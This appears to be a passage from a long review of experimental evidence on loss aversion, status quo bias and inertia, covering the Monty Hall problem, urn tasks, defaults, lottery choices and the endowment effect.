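| Where the money is | What the host does | Anna stays | Anna switches |
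|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Opens door 2 or door 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Door 2 | Opens door 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Door 3 | Opens door 2 | 0 | 100 |

Each row has a probability of one third, so switching wins with probability 2/3. When the host opens an empty door, the probability that the money is behind Anna's door stays the same, because he can always find an empty one among the other two, but the probability that it is behind the door he left closed rises. *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* (Wilcox, 2024) gives the general principle that evidence favors the hypothesis that makes it more likely. If the money is behind door 2, the host is certain to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he opens door 3 only half the time. So once he has opened door 3, door 2 is twice as likely as door 1 to hide the money.

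The answer depends on the host's rule, which popular versions of the puzzle usually left out, as Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, point out. Let a be the probability that the host opens door 3 if the money is behind door 1, and b the probability that he opens it if the money is behind door 2. After he opens door 3, Anna wins by staying with probability

a / (a + b)

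Under the standard rule, a is ½ and b is 1, so Anna's chance of winning if she stays is 1/3. If the host opens one of the other doors at random and it happens to be empty, a and b are both ½, and her chance is also ½. If he offers the switch only to people who picked the right door, b is zero and switching always loses. A contestant who does not know which rule the host follows may therefore have a good reason to stay.

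### What the theory predicts for someone who knows the odds

If Anna knows the odds and treats door 1 as her reference point, the state-by-state comparison gives her a gain of 100 euros with probability 2/3 and a loss of 100 euros with probability 1/3. With the standard parameters, switching is worth

0.513 × 57.5 − 0.349 × 129.5 = −15.7

So she stays, which costs her 33 euros on average. She would need a bonus of almost 24 euros to switch, even though the other door is twice as likely to win. The size of the prize cancels out, so she switches only if λ is below 0.513 / 0.349, or about 1.47. Without probability weighting, the limit would be 2. Weighting makes her more reluctant to switch because it reduces the weight on the likely gain and slightly increases the weight on the less likely loss.

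If the player measures gains and losses from the money she had before the game, switching is worth 29.5 and staying is worth 19.3, so she switches, however loss-averse she is.

Published estimates of λ fall on both sides of 1.47, so a mixture of answers would be consistent with the theory. Experimenters can get a sharper prediction by adding doors and having the host open all but one of the doors the person did not pick.

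| Doors | Chance that switching wins | A person who knows this switches if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 99/100 | About 23 |

The last figure is rough, but hardly anyone is loss-averse enough for that to matter.

### Most people think the odds are even

*Monty Hall's Three Doors for Dummies*, by Morone and Fiore, reports that people switched in only 28.7 percent of rounds in an experiment Daniel Friedman published in 1998. In Morone and Fiore's own replication at the University of Bari, people switched in 41.5 percent of rounds.

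The most common error is to think that two closed doors must mean an even chance for each. *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* (Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson, 2015) reviews the evidence that people hold this belief. The belief does not by itself explain why most people stay, since it makes the two doors equally good. But someone who holds it faces, as far as she knows, the same choice as Anna with her two sealed boxes. She has no reason to switch, so any slight pull toward her own door is enough to keep her there, whether from a λ above 0.93, a little anticipated regret, or habit. The rate in Bari is very close to the 42 percent of first swap offers that contestants accepted on *Deal or No Deal*, where the odds really were even.

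Tubau and colleagues describe experiments in which people played a 100-door version once. After seeing 98 of the other 99 doors opened, between 30 and 50 percent still stayed with their first choice. Loss aversion cannot account for this if they knew the odds, so the result is hard to explain without the mistaken belief that the two remaining doors are equally likely. Most of those who switched also held this belief, so a person who switches has not necessarily understood the problem.

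Independent evidence also suggests that people prefer to stay. They report more regret when they lose after switching than when they lose after staying, and in one of the experiments that Tubau and colleagues review, participants later overestimated how often they had switched and lost. In another, participants first watched a virtual player. All of those who saw the player win 90 percent of the time by staying also stayed, but those who saw switching do equally well switched less than half the time. Someone who took that 90 percent as her own chance of winning should switch if her loss-aversion coefficient λ is below 4.2, so either the participants did not believe the record applied to them or something other than loss aversion kept them from switching.

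This pull also slows learning, because people who rarely switch seldom see it succeed. In Friedman's data, people switched more in later rounds and after switching had built up a larger lead in winnings. Mueser and Granberg report that he called the mistake a "pseudo-anomaly", meaning a temporary response to an unfamiliar problem. That seems too optimistic, because after about 250 rounds of one experiment in the review by Tubau and colleagues, only one of 17 participants seemed able to explain the best strategy. Some people who noticed that switching did better thought the computer was biased toward switching.

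The evidence conflicts on whether larger incentives increase switching. In Friedman's regression, as Morone and Fiore reprint it, stronger incentives were associated with less switching. Tubau and colleagues, citing another experiment, consider larger rewards the most effective remedy so far for the failure to switch. If larger prizes do increase switching, cumulative prospect theory does not explain why, because the prize cancels out of its prediction.

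Discussion may work better than practice. Slembeck and Tyran (2002), in *Do Institutions Promote Rationality?*, found that communication and competition could eliminate the error. Group members can pass on a correct argument about the odds, but it is less clear why talking would make them less averse to losses. This is some evidence that the error comes mostly from a mistaken belief about the odds rather than from loss aversion.

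### Making the odds plain

A better way to separate mistaken beliefs from loss aversion is to offer a person both of the other doors in exchange for her own. Her chances are the same as in the original game, but she no longer has to work out what an open door means. She should now switch if she had stayed because she thought the odds were even, but still stay if she knew the odds and was loss averse.

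James, Friedman and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Dissecting the Monty Hall Anomaly*. Each of 77 students played 30 rounds with colored dice in place of doors. When the experimenter ruled out a color, as in the original game, students switched in 44.6 percent of rounds. When they could switch to both of the other colors, they did so in 91.7 percent. The 91.7 percent figure comes from only about eight people, but the other comparisons are consistent with it. Students switched in about 84 percent of rounds across all six versions that offered both colors, compared with 48 percent across the four that did not.

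James and colleagues also tested several other explanations for why people stay. Students switched no more readily when a die picked the color for them, which is evidence against the idea that they stayed because they felt attached to their own pick or thought they had some skill at guessing. They also switched no more often when the experimenter didn't know the answer, so suspicion of the experimenter doesn't seem to explain staying either. The researchers found only weak evidence that the timing of the die roll mattered.

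The status quo could still be the reference point even though picking one's own color had no effect, because students hold their color whether they or a die picked it. The high switching rates are a bigger problem for that idea. If these students were about as loss-averse as the students in Campos-Mercade and colleagues' study, whose median λ was 1.66, fewer than half should have had a λ below 1.47.

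Morone and Fiore had tried nearly the same change earlier and found a much smaller effect. They assigned 20 people to each of three versions and paid half a euro for every win over ten rounds.

| What people could have instead of their own door | Switched |
|---|---|
| The closed door, after the computer opened an empty one | 41.5% |
| The closed door and the open empty one together | 45.5% |
| Both other doors, with neither open | 58% |

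They concluded that errors about probability were not the main cause, and suggested status quo bias instead. A switching rate of 58 percent is not far from what the theory predicts if the door is the reference point. Individual behavior fits less well, because a person with a fixed λ should always switch or never switch. Of the 20 people in the last version, seven always switched, three never did, and the other ten did some of each. The rate also rose to 75 percent by the final round. Confusion about an odd-looking task would explain that better than a stable dislike of losing one's door.

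It is not obvious why the two experiments differ so much. The result from James and colleagues deserves more weight because they had more participants, and because their students already switched in at least 70 percent of the first ten rounds in every version that offered both colors. Their result allows for some attachment to the status quo, but much less than the original game seems to show.

Both experiments repeat the choice, which makes their results harder to interpret. Over ten rounds, someone who always switches has only about an 8 percent chance of winning fewer prizes than by always staying. If she judges the ten rounds as a whole, the standard weighting and value functions imply that she switches at any λ below about 6.6. A loss-averse person could therefore switch throughout the experiment and still refuse to switch if offered the choice only once. The cleanest test would offer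 people both of the other doors once, with a larger prize.

The round-by-round data also help show whether people simply learn from wins. In the Slembeck and Tyran results that Morone and Fiore reprint, people who had just switched and won were 33 percentage points more likely to switch again, and those who had just switched and lost were 21 points less likely, both compared with people who had stayed. Reinforcement, the tendency to repeat whatever has paid off, would produce this pattern. In Bari, people who had just switched were 35 points more likely to switch again after a win and 27 points more likely after a loss. This looks more like inertia, a tendency to repeat a choice whatever its outcome, though it may also reflect lasting differences between people who understood the game and people who did not. In either case, people were repeating the act of switching, which meant giving up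 a door every time.

### When a success is a reason to switch

Charness and Levin, in *When Optimal Choices Feel Wrong*, devised a task in which a person should often switch after a win and stay after a loss. Students drew a ball from one of two urns on a screen. The computer replaced the ball, and they then drew a second ball from either urn. What the urns held depended on a hidden state, which was equally likely to be "up" or "down" and stayed the same for both draws. This is the second of three treatments:

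| | Left urn | Right urn |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 black, 2 white | 6 black |
| Down | 2 black, 4 white | 6 white |
| Pay for a black ball | 30 cents | 35 cents |

Drawing a black ball from the left urn, which is a win, raises the probability of "up" to 2/3. The right urn then pays 35 cents with probability 2/3, while the left urn pays 30 cents with probability 5/9, so the right urn offers both a larger payment and a better chance of getting it. Drawing a white ball, which is a loss, lowers the probability of "up" to 1/3. The left urn then pays 13.3 cents on average and the right urn 11.7, so the student should stay with the left urn. A student who stays after a win and switches after a loss therefore makes the wrong choice in both cases.

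After a first draw from the right urn, which reveals the state, the same rule gives the correct answer, and students erred at most 5 percent of the time. After a first draw from the left urn, the error rate in the two paid treatments was about 48 percent.

In the third treatment, Charness and Levin paid only for the second draw and did not say which color would pay until the student had seen the first ball. The first draw therefore carried the same information but could not feel like a win or a loss. The table shows how often students drew from the left urn again when the experimenters had made them start there.

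| First ball | First draw paid | First draw unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Winning color | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| Losing color | 43.6% | 57.6% |

When the first draw was unpaid, its color changed the proportion of students who stayed by 44 percentage points, in the direction that correct updating requires. The change was only 7 points when the draw was paid. Payment apparently drew students toward urns that had won and away from urns that had lost, which nearly cancelled the effect of what they had learned from the ball.

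Reinforcement explains this difference much better than cumulative prospect theory. If students measured gains and losses from the money they already had, the theory predicts that they would switch to the right urn after a black ball whatever their λ. If they used the left urn as their reference point, it predicts that they would stay only if their λ was above about 2. But the second draw offered the same amounts with the same probabilities in both treatments, so neither version of the theory explains why the error rate fell when the first draw was unpaid. Practice may explain part of the fall, since the unpaid group played 80 rounds instead of 60 and always began with the left urn.

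The paid treatments also show a sign of inertia. Students who had chosen the left urn themselves drew from it again 5 to 15 percentage points more often than those who had to start there. Charness and Levin call this a "taste for consistency". Selection could equally explain it, because students who chose the left urn first may have liked it better.

Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li (2016), in *Inertia and Decision Making*, changed the contents of the urns to separate inertia from reinforcement. In their first study, one urn held four winning balls out of six and the other held two, and the hidden state determined which was which. With these urns, correct updating and reinforcement both favored staying after a win and switching after a loss, so anyone who stayed after a loss was following neither.

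The 45 students made the wrong choice 22 percent of the time after a loss, when they should have switched, and 10 percent of the time after a win, when they should have stayed. The gap appeared whether or not students had chosen the first urn themselves. When they had chosen it freely, they took longer over the second choice after a loss (1.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.84 after a win), which suggests they had to overcome an impulse to repeat the first choice. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about wanting to be consistent showed more inertia.

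Loss aversion with the urn as the reference point also predicts staying after a loss, but far more often than students did. Switching raises the chance of drawing a winning ball from 4/9 to 5/9, and with the standard weights that is enough to make people switch only if their λ is below about 1.23. If these students had a λ typical of other students, more than half should have stayed with the losing urn, but fewer than a quarter did. A mild habit of repeating the last choice describes their behavior better. In a second study, where reinforcement and correct updating conflicted as in Charness and Levin's experiment, the habit appeared only after free choices.

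### When switching costs money

Switching was free in all these tasks, but Ashby and Teodorescu (2019) charged for it in *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences*. In their experiment, 131 people chose 50 times between two options with slightly varying payoffs, then did the same with two more pairs. The options paid 16 and 22 points on average in one pair, 13 and 25 in another, and 19 each in the third. People saw only the payoff of the option they had picked, so they had to try both to learn which was better. Each switch cost 0, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group, and 40 points were worth one cent.

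The cost of switching made people repeat their choices more, including bad ones. Ashby and Teodorescu looked at ten choices near the end of each pair with unequal options. At that point, anyone on the worse option would still have gained on average by paying to switch.

| Cost of switching | Chose the better option all ten times | Share of those who never switched who were on the better option |
|---|---|---|
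| 0 | 58% | 100% |
| 10 points | 74% | 81% |
| 20 points | 77% | 78% |

The switching cost stopped people who had found the better option from leaving it, but it also kept some people on the worse option to the end. Over all 50 choices, people picked the better option less often when switching cost more.

When switching was free, nobody chose the worse option in all ten of those choices. If people were attached enough to an option to keep it even when it was inferior, at least a few should have done so, and the experiment therefore provides no evidence of such an attachment. But cumulative prospect theory does not necessarily predict one here. Even in the closer pair, the better option paid less than the worse one only about 8 percent of the time, so a person who knew the averages and took the worse option as her reference point would have had little reason to fear switching.

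When switching carries a fee, loss aversion could add to the reluctance to switch, since the fee is a certain loss and the improvement is uncertain. But the result can be explained without loss aversion. With a gap of 6 points and a fee of 10, someone who considers only her next choice loses 4 points on average by switching, even if she weighs gains and losses equally. The same calculation favors staying in three of the four combinations of gap and fee. A person who has never tried the other option also does not know that it pays more. Inertia from too little exploration therefore fits these data best. Reinforcement may have contributed, because every option paid a positive amount almost every time, which gave people a reason to be satisfied with the one they had.

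In a second study, Ashby and Teodorescu made the better option the worse one halfway through. The fee again led people to repeat both good and bad choices, and the reversal had little detectable effect on that pattern.

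## Tests with different lotteries and a default

Most real choices are between options that differ in risk or quality, such as two pension funds, and often one of them takes effect if the person does nothing. Experimenters can study such choices by making an option the default for some people and not for others, then comparing how many choose it. People usually choose an option more often when it is the default. It is much less clear whether loss aversion is the reason, because a default is both something a person could lose and what they get by doing nothing.

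### Hypothetical questions and a replication

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 questionnaire presented each decision in several versions. In one version of an investment question, people had inherited money and chose where to invest it. In the others, the money was already in one of the investments. Six questions had four options each. For 17 of these 24 options, people chose the option most often when it was the status quo, less often when there was no status quo, and least often when another option was the status quo. For 14 options, the difference in how often people chose it as the status quo and as an alternative to the status quo was statistically significant.

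Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculate that the original tests, which had small samples, had on average only a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size originally reported. They registered a plan in advance and put four of the questions to Americans online, 311 in a first round and 316 a year later. Participants had to state correctly what the status quo was before they could choose.

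| Question | How much being the status quo multiplied the odds of choosing an option |
|---|---|
| Dividing a road-safety budget | At least 2.5 |
| Choosing an investment portfolio | 1.7 to 3.2 |
| Choosing a job at one of four colleges | 1.8 to 4.9 |
| Choosing the color of a car | No consistent effect |

If 25 percent of people choose an option when something else is the status quo, and making it the status quo multiplies the odds by 2.5, then 45 percent will choose it. The effects are smaller compared with the neutral version. For the portfolios, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.9.

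The replication therefore supports status quo bias in three of the four questions. Only the portfolio question is about risk, and its effect was the weakest of the three. The moderate-risk and high-risk portfolios showed no significant effect in either comparison. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car color question differs from the rest because changing the color is plainly free and has a certain result, whereas someone who takes a new job may have to move house and may dislike the place. If they are right, some of the bias in the other questions is a sensible worry about drawbacks that were left out of the questions.

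### A risky lottery as the default

Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, removed most of these complications. Students at the University of St Andrews each made a single choice between lotteries and then played the chosen lottery for real money. Lottery A paid £2, £4 or £6 with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. Lottery B had the same expected value of £4.50 and a larger top prize, but its payoffs were more spread out, so any risk-averse person who follows expected utility theory prefers A. In one group, each student received an envelope with a card for lottery B before seeing the alternatives.

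| What students could choose | Students | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, with no default | 74 | 34% |
| A, B or a worse version of A, with no default | 78 | 45% |
| A, B or a worse version of A, with B already in hand | 59 | 61% |

Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou emphasize the rise from 34 to 61 percent (p = 0.003). They calculate that the default may have made up to 44 percent of the risk-averse students risk-seeking. But the group that held B also saw a third lottery, added as a decoy to make A look better. A cleaner comparison is between the two groups that saw the same three lotteries. In that comparison, the default raised the share choosing B by 16 percentage points (p of about 0.06) and may have made up to 31 percent of the risk-averse students risk-seeking.

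If the reference point is fixed, the theory predicts that the card has no effect, because it does not change what any lottery pays. The two rules with an uncertain reference point make different predictions. Lotteries A and B are both worth £4.50 on average, so under a state-by-state comparison, exchanging B for A is a bet with an expected value of zero. If we ignore curvature and probability weighting, anyone with a λ above 1 keeps B.

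Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou instead explain the result with Kőszegi and Rabin's model, in which a person compares whole distributions. They state that the model fits for any λ above 1 and a wide range of utility functions. This cannot be right for a risk-averse person. In the version they use, a loss-averse person values each additional pound no more than the one before, whatever level she compares it with. She therefore never prefers the more spread-out of two lotteries with the same mean, whichever she expected to get. Under the model, she may dislike B less, and perhaps come close to indifference, but she cannot prefer B. The data do not quite rule out indifference, because 61 percent of 59 students is not significantly more than half.

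Inertia may also have led some students to keep B, because those who gave it up had to wait for an experimenter to change their card. However, everyone had to make a choice on a screen, and only one student who held B mentioned convenience. In that group, 68 percent of the usable explanations mentioned the largest possible reward, compared with 31 percent in the group that chose between A and B with no default. The card seems to have drawn students' attention to B's main attraction, though they may have come up with their reasons after choosing.

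### Starting from a sure sum or from a gamble

*An Endowment Effect for Risk* (Sprenger, 2010) studied 136 students at the University of California, San Diego, without first giving them anything to own. Half compared a fixed gamble with a list of rising sure amounts. The other half compared a fixed sure amount with a list of gambles with rising chances of winning. The instructions called the options only "Option A" and "Option B", and nothing suggested a trade. Sprenger expected the fixed option, which always came first, to become the reference point.

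After excluding people who switched back and forth within a list, he had 122 subjects. Those who started from a gamble were close to risk-neutral, while those who started from a sure amount were clearly risk-averse. The share of risk-averse answers was nearly twice as high in the second group, and the odds of such an answer were three to four times as high. Expected utility theory and ordinary cumulative prospect theory both predict that the two groups will have the same attitude to risk.

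The possible reference points give quite different numbers for two of the choices subjects faced. The first two rows of the table use the standard parameters, and the third uses the λ of 3.4 that Sprenger estimated from the choices that started from a sure sum.

| What people measure from | Sure sum as good as an even chance of $30 | Chance of $30 as good as a sure $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Their wealth before the experiment | $11.20 | 42% |
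| The fixed option, state by state | $22.00 | 60% |
| The fixed option, comparing whole distributions | $15.00 | 52% |

Sprenger's median subjects valued the gambles at close to their expected value, here $15. This favors Kőszegi and Rabin's rule over the state-by-state rule, the opposite of what the St Andrews choices suggest. (His λ looks higher than other estimates because money also has a value of its own in this model. In total, a lost dollar counts 2.2 times as much as a gained one.) Kőszegi and Rabin's rule also predicted the answers fairly well when the fixed option was a gamble over $10 and $30 and the alternatives paid $30 or nothing. It did less well in the reverse case, where it predicted risk neutrality but subjects departed from it at intermediate probabilities.

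The result also counts against a refinement proposed by Kőszegi and Rabin, in which a person correctly foresees her choice and measures gains and losses from it. The available choices are the same whichever option comes first, so under this refinement the groups should not differ. Sprenger concludes that people measured from whatever they looked at first. Stapling copies of banknotes to some of the answer sheets, to make the fixed option more tangible, had almost no effect.

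In *Expectations as Endowments*, Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave people an item and varied the chance that they would be allowed to trade it. People with a smaller chance of trading, who could expect to take the item home, more often chose to keep it. Everyone owned the item, so ownership alone cannot explain the difference. This result favors expectations over the status quo as the reference point, but it cannot show whether people compare whole distributions or measure gains and losses from a single expected level. Goette and colleagues, however, found practically no average effect when they threatened people with a forced exchange.

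### Gambles with known and unknown odds

Maltz and Romagnoli asked whether status quo bias depends on how well people know the odds. In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (2015), 143 students at New York University chose between a gamble that paid $10 or $4 and 15 alternatives. They then received a card saying that they owned the $10-or-$4 gamble, and answered the same questions again as offers to switch. The color of a chip drawn from a bag determined each payoff. Some bags held 50 chips of each color. The mix in the others depended on the last digits of a stock index, so nobody knew the odds, which economists call ambiguity.

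| Odds of the gamble they held | Odds of the alternative | Students | Increase in choosing the gamble they held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 33 | 4 points (not significant) |
| Known | Unknown | 43 | 12 points |
| Unknown | Known | 31 | 10 points |
| Unknown | Unknown | 36 | 1 point (not significant) |

A simple dislike of ambiguity cannot explain this pattern, because people also stuck with a gamble with unknown odds when the alternative had known ones. Even where the bias appeared, it was small, and an alternative that was about 5 or 6 percent better on average was enough to offset it.

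The first row is a hard test for cumulative prospect theory. One of the alternatives paid $10 or $6 from a separate bag, which is better by any standard than the $10 or $4 from the gamble a person already holds. But with the standard parameters, a person who measures gains and losses state by state from her own gamble turns the alternative down, because hers might pay $10 when the new one pays $6. Over the 15 questions, the theory predicts that anyone with a λ above about 1.66 would switch to her own gamble seven more times once she owned it. It predicts three more switches with a λ of 1.31 and zero on balance with 1.07. The students switched 0.39 times more on average, with a margin of error of about 0.7. Kőszegi and Rabin's rule comes closer but still predicts too many extra switches. Maltz and Romagnoli calculate 1.5 from Sprenger's estimate of λ.

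Students may have repeated their first answers from memory, which would hide a bias, but they could do this equally well in the two treatments where the bias appeared. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that people favor the status quo when the alternative is of a different kind and hard to compare with it. This fits their data well, but it does not explain why so many people kept Bar-Hillel and Neter's lottery tickets, which differed only in their numbers.

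### Does a default lose its effect with repetition?

Krieger and Felder (2013) tested whether a default keeps its effect when people choose repeatedly. In *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?*, 70 German students chose a health insurance policy in each of four periods. The five policies required the student to pay 0, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of any medical bill, and premiums were lower for policies with a larger share. The default was full coverage in one group and the 50 percent policy in another, while a third group had no default. Krieger and Felder measured each student's attitude to risk beforehand and matched the groups on it.

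The table gives the average share of the bill that students chose to pay themselves.

| Period | No default | Full coverage as default | 50 percent policy as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.1% | 23.0% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 35.8% | 32.2% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 27.4% | 33.0% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 31.3% | 32.6% |

In the first period, students with full coverage as the default chose to pay a share of their medical bills that was 9 percentage points lower than students with no default (p = 0.034). The 50 percent default made no significant difference in that period, and neither default did in later periods. Loss aversion predicts a much larger effect in the first period. With the standard parameters, everyone who measured gains and losses from the default policy should have kept it, because every change risked a loss, either a medical bill for those with full coverage or a wasted premium for those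 without it. The average share would then have been 0 percent with the full-coverage default and 50 percent with the other default, instead of 23.0 and 33.5 percent.

The fading of the default's effect is less certain than the averages suggest. With about 23 students in a group, a true effect of 9 points could easily have produced the 3.6-point difference seen in the second period, and the full-coverage default still had a significant effect in that period in an analysis that also controlled for students' background. The likelihood and cost of illness also changed between periods. Students had little financial reason to think hard. In the first period, full coverage was worth on average 24 experimental units less than the 50 percent policy, or 4 euro cents, which amounts to 20 cents over the five draws that determined their pay.

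The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of sequential exchange offers. A student who switched away from full coverage in the first period found it preselected again in the second, so her own choice never became the new status quo. The periods were independent, and students did not find out whether they had fallen ill until the end, but they could learn how to compare policies. If this learning is enough to weaken a default, Anna should resist her tenth offer less than her first, whereas a reference point that moves with each new box implies that she resists every offer equally.

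Outside the laboratory, status quo bias can last for years. According to Xiao and colleagues, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that Harvard employees stayed with the health plan they had first chosen even when a more attractive one was available, and that teachers rarely changed how they divided their retirement contributions. These people could let an old choice continue without reviewing it, whereas Krieger and Felder's students had to confirm or change their policy every few minutes. Krieger and Felder suggest that regular active decisions would give insurance customers the same kind of practice.

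### Inaction as a rival explanation

In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* (2006), David Gal argues that all this evidence can be explained without loss aversion. He starts from the idea that people act only when they have a motive. Someone who is indifferent between two options has no motive to change, so she keeps what she has. If preferences were exact, this would rarely matter, because a penny would break the tie. But people often can't say precisely how much a thing is worth to them. If a mug seems about as good as any sum between 3 and 7 dollars, its owner will not sell it for less than 7 dollars and a buyer will not pay more than 3, even though neither dislikes losses more than they like gains.

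To show that inertia can occur where loss aversion cannot, Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter from one mint that they could exchange, with hardly any effort, for a quarter from another. More than 85 percent chose to keep their coin. Exchanging one quarter for another involves no loss, so the students most likely kept theirs because they had no reason to exchange it.

Simple inertia should disappear when people have a reason to trade. Gal accepts this and uses it to explain why a few cents persuaded most people to trade identical objects in Gretchen Chapman's experiment. The same argument works for Bar-Hillel and Neter's pens and same-number tickets, but not for their tickets with different numbers, which about half of the students refused to exchange even for a bonus. An inertia theorist would have to say that two equivalent tickets are hard to compare. Since the only difficulty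 is that one may win when the other loses, the theorist would come close to conceding that people think about the possible loss.

Gal thinks the reluctance to accept even bets is also a preference for doing nothing. He gave 133 students two hypothetical tasks. When he asked how much they would need to win to accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars, fewer than 2 percent would accept a win of 100 dollars, and the median answer was 500 dollars, far more than the 274 dollars that the standard parameters imply. When he asked them to divide 100 dollars between a safe 3 percent return and an even chance of doubling or losing the money, 23 percent put everything into the bet and another 55 percent put in some.

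Inertia predicts this change because the second task has no obvious status quo. But the change proves less than Gal suggests. Someone who measures gains and losses from the 100 dollars would bet all of it only if their λ were below about 0.93, and the 23 percent who did so are close to the share of gain-seeking people in other studies. The students who split the money are harder to explain, unless they did not regard an imaginary 100 dollars as theirs to lose. Gal himself thinks inertia makes loss aversion unnecessary but does not disprove it.

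### The same bet with and without a default

Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, compared two wordings of the same bet for real money. In the first, Israeli students said whether they wanted to play a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 agorot (10 shekels, or about 2.70 dollars). In the second, they chose between the gamble and zero for certain. Refusing the gamble is the status quo only in the first wording. The gamble was accepted by 32 percent with the first wording and 49 percent with the second (p = 0.016).

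Loss aversion measured from present wealth predicts the same answer to both wordings of the question, so it can't explain the 17-point difference. The default had an effect only when the amounts looked large. When other students saw the same bet stated as 10 shekels, 53 percent accepted it in the first wording and 52 percent in the second.

A further experiment left out the option of doing nothing. Seventy-two students chose between an even chance of winning or losing 10 shekels and an even chance of winning or losing 20. Anyone with a λ above 0.93 should take the smaller bet, but 58 percent took the larger one. A general fondness for risk does not explain this, because only 31 percent chose the riskier gamble when the researchers added 20 shekels to every outcome so that no one could lose. The students were less cautious when they could lose money, the opposite of what loss aversion predicts.

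Ert and Erev do find loss aversion when the stakes are high, and in long experiments without feedback in which the expected values are hard to work out. Their results count most strongly against the idea that a person's λ stays the same from one decision to the next.

### More options and more staying

Another test changes the number of alternatives. If Anna prefers box 2 to box 1, adding a third box may lead her to choose that one instead, but it gives her no reason to keep box 1. This holds for every theory in which she ranks the options from a fixed reference point, including cumulative prospect theory. It may not hold if she keeps the status quo to avoid a difficult decision, because more options can make the decision harder.

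In Dean (2008), *Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets*, people chose one lottery from a small set, and that lottery became the status quo in their next choice. When the next set was large, some chose the status quo over options they had preferred to it in small sets. This happened even when the added lotteries were plainly worse than those already on offer, so the number of options seems to have mattered more than any difficulty in ranking them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had also found a stronger bias with more options.

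The results from the small sets are evidence against inertia. When the status quo was a moderately risky lottery, people sometimes switched to a much riskier one that they would not otherwise have chosen. Inertia can explain why people keep the status quo, but not why it affects which alternative they switch to. A reference point that changes preferences can explain this effect. Dean concludes that different processes may be at work in small and large sets.

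Sprenger's experiment supports the same reply to Gal. His subjects had to tick an option on every line, so doing nothing was never possible, yet their attitude to risk depended on where they started. Defenders of loss aversion can also point to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 questions about pairs of bets, in which neither bet was a default. Ert and Erev answer this kind of evidence with their own experiment, which used a list of bets. Loss aversion appeared when the bet with the same expected value as the fixed one was near the bottom of the list, but not when it was in the middle, perhaps because people judged each bet by comparing it with those next to it.

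### Do the more loss-averse demand higher prices?

If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, the people who dislike losses most should show the largest gap between the price at which they would sell a lottery ticket and the price they would pay for one. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, work out how strong the link should be. Take a ticket with an even chance of paying h, and ignore probability weighting. With a state-by-state comparison and an exponent of β in the value function, the two prices are

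- Buying price: h / (1 + λ^(1/β))
- Selling price: h × λ^(1/β) / (1 + λ^(1/β))

The selling price is therefore λ^(1/β) times the buying price. With β at 0.88, the ratio is 1 when λ is 1 and 2.5 when λ is 2.25. Kőszegi and Rabin's rule gives a different formula, but the ratio still rises with λ.

The researchers measured loss aversion and the prices people put on lottery tickets in surveys of 4,000 American adults, all with real payments. They found a clear endowment effect in every sample, but little sign that it was larger among more loss-averse people. This was true for three measures of loss aversion and after correcting for measurement error. Lottery tickets were a good choice because they pay in money, which is also what the loss aversion measures use. If the researchers had used mugs, a weak link could mean that people treat money and mugs differently.

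The theory implies that the two prices add up to h, so they should be perfectly negatively correlated. In the surveys, they were either uncorrelated or weakly negatively correlated. Selling prices instead correlated with people's answers when they compared a fixed lottery with various sure amounts, and buying prices with their answers when they compared a fixed sure amount with various lotteries. These correlations were as high as 0.66. Sprenger used these two kinds of list. The data therefore support his idea that the fixed option acts as a starting point, but give little support to loss aversion as the cause.

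One alternative Chapman and colleagues favor is cautious utility, a theory in which people are unsure what a ticket is worth to them, so they sell only at the top of the range of values they consider possible and buy only at the bottom. This is close to Gal's account of the mug, with caution in place of inertia. It allows a person to have a large endowment effect without being averse to losses in bets.

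Some evidence supports the theory. Dean and Ortoleva found a positive correlation between loss aversion and the endowment effect among students in 2019, and Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann found one in 2022 for a physical object among Germans who were not students. Chapman and colleagues partly reproduced the student result at the University of Pittsburgh, and the American surveys show weak signs of the same correlation among people who scored in the top 5 to 10 percent on an intelligence test. The correlation may therefore exist among people who think about the questions in the way the theory assumes. But Fehr and Kübler found no correlation in a representative German sample, using a simple exchange task and hypothetical bets. If the theory describes how people in general treat what they own, the correlation should appear in samples like this one, and so far it mostly has not.

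### How to separate inaction from loss aversion

In most experiments, people are given an option and keep it if they do nothing. Dean cites two studies that tried to separate a preference for the current state from a preference for inaction. Ritov and Baron (1992) found only a preference for inaction, while Schweitzer (1994) found that both had similar effects.

With identical lotteries, an experimenter could separately vary which ticket a person holds and what happens if she says nothing. Suppose Anna holds ticket 1, and ticket 2 comes with a bonus of 1 euro. The table shows which ticket she ends up with if only one of the two explanations is correct, assuming λ = 2.25 and a prize of 100 euros.

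| If Anna says nothing | Loss aversion, measured from the ticket she holds | Preference for inaction |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps ticket 1 | Ticket 1 | Ticket 1 |
| She gets ticket 2 and the bonus | Ticket 1, because she objects | Ticket 2 |
| The host waits until she picks one | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2, for the bonus |

In Arlen and Tontrup's experiment, agents made trades for people, and most people let the trades stand. This is close to the case in the second row. The result fits a preference for inaction, but it also fits loss aversion if the agent's trade had already moved the reference point.

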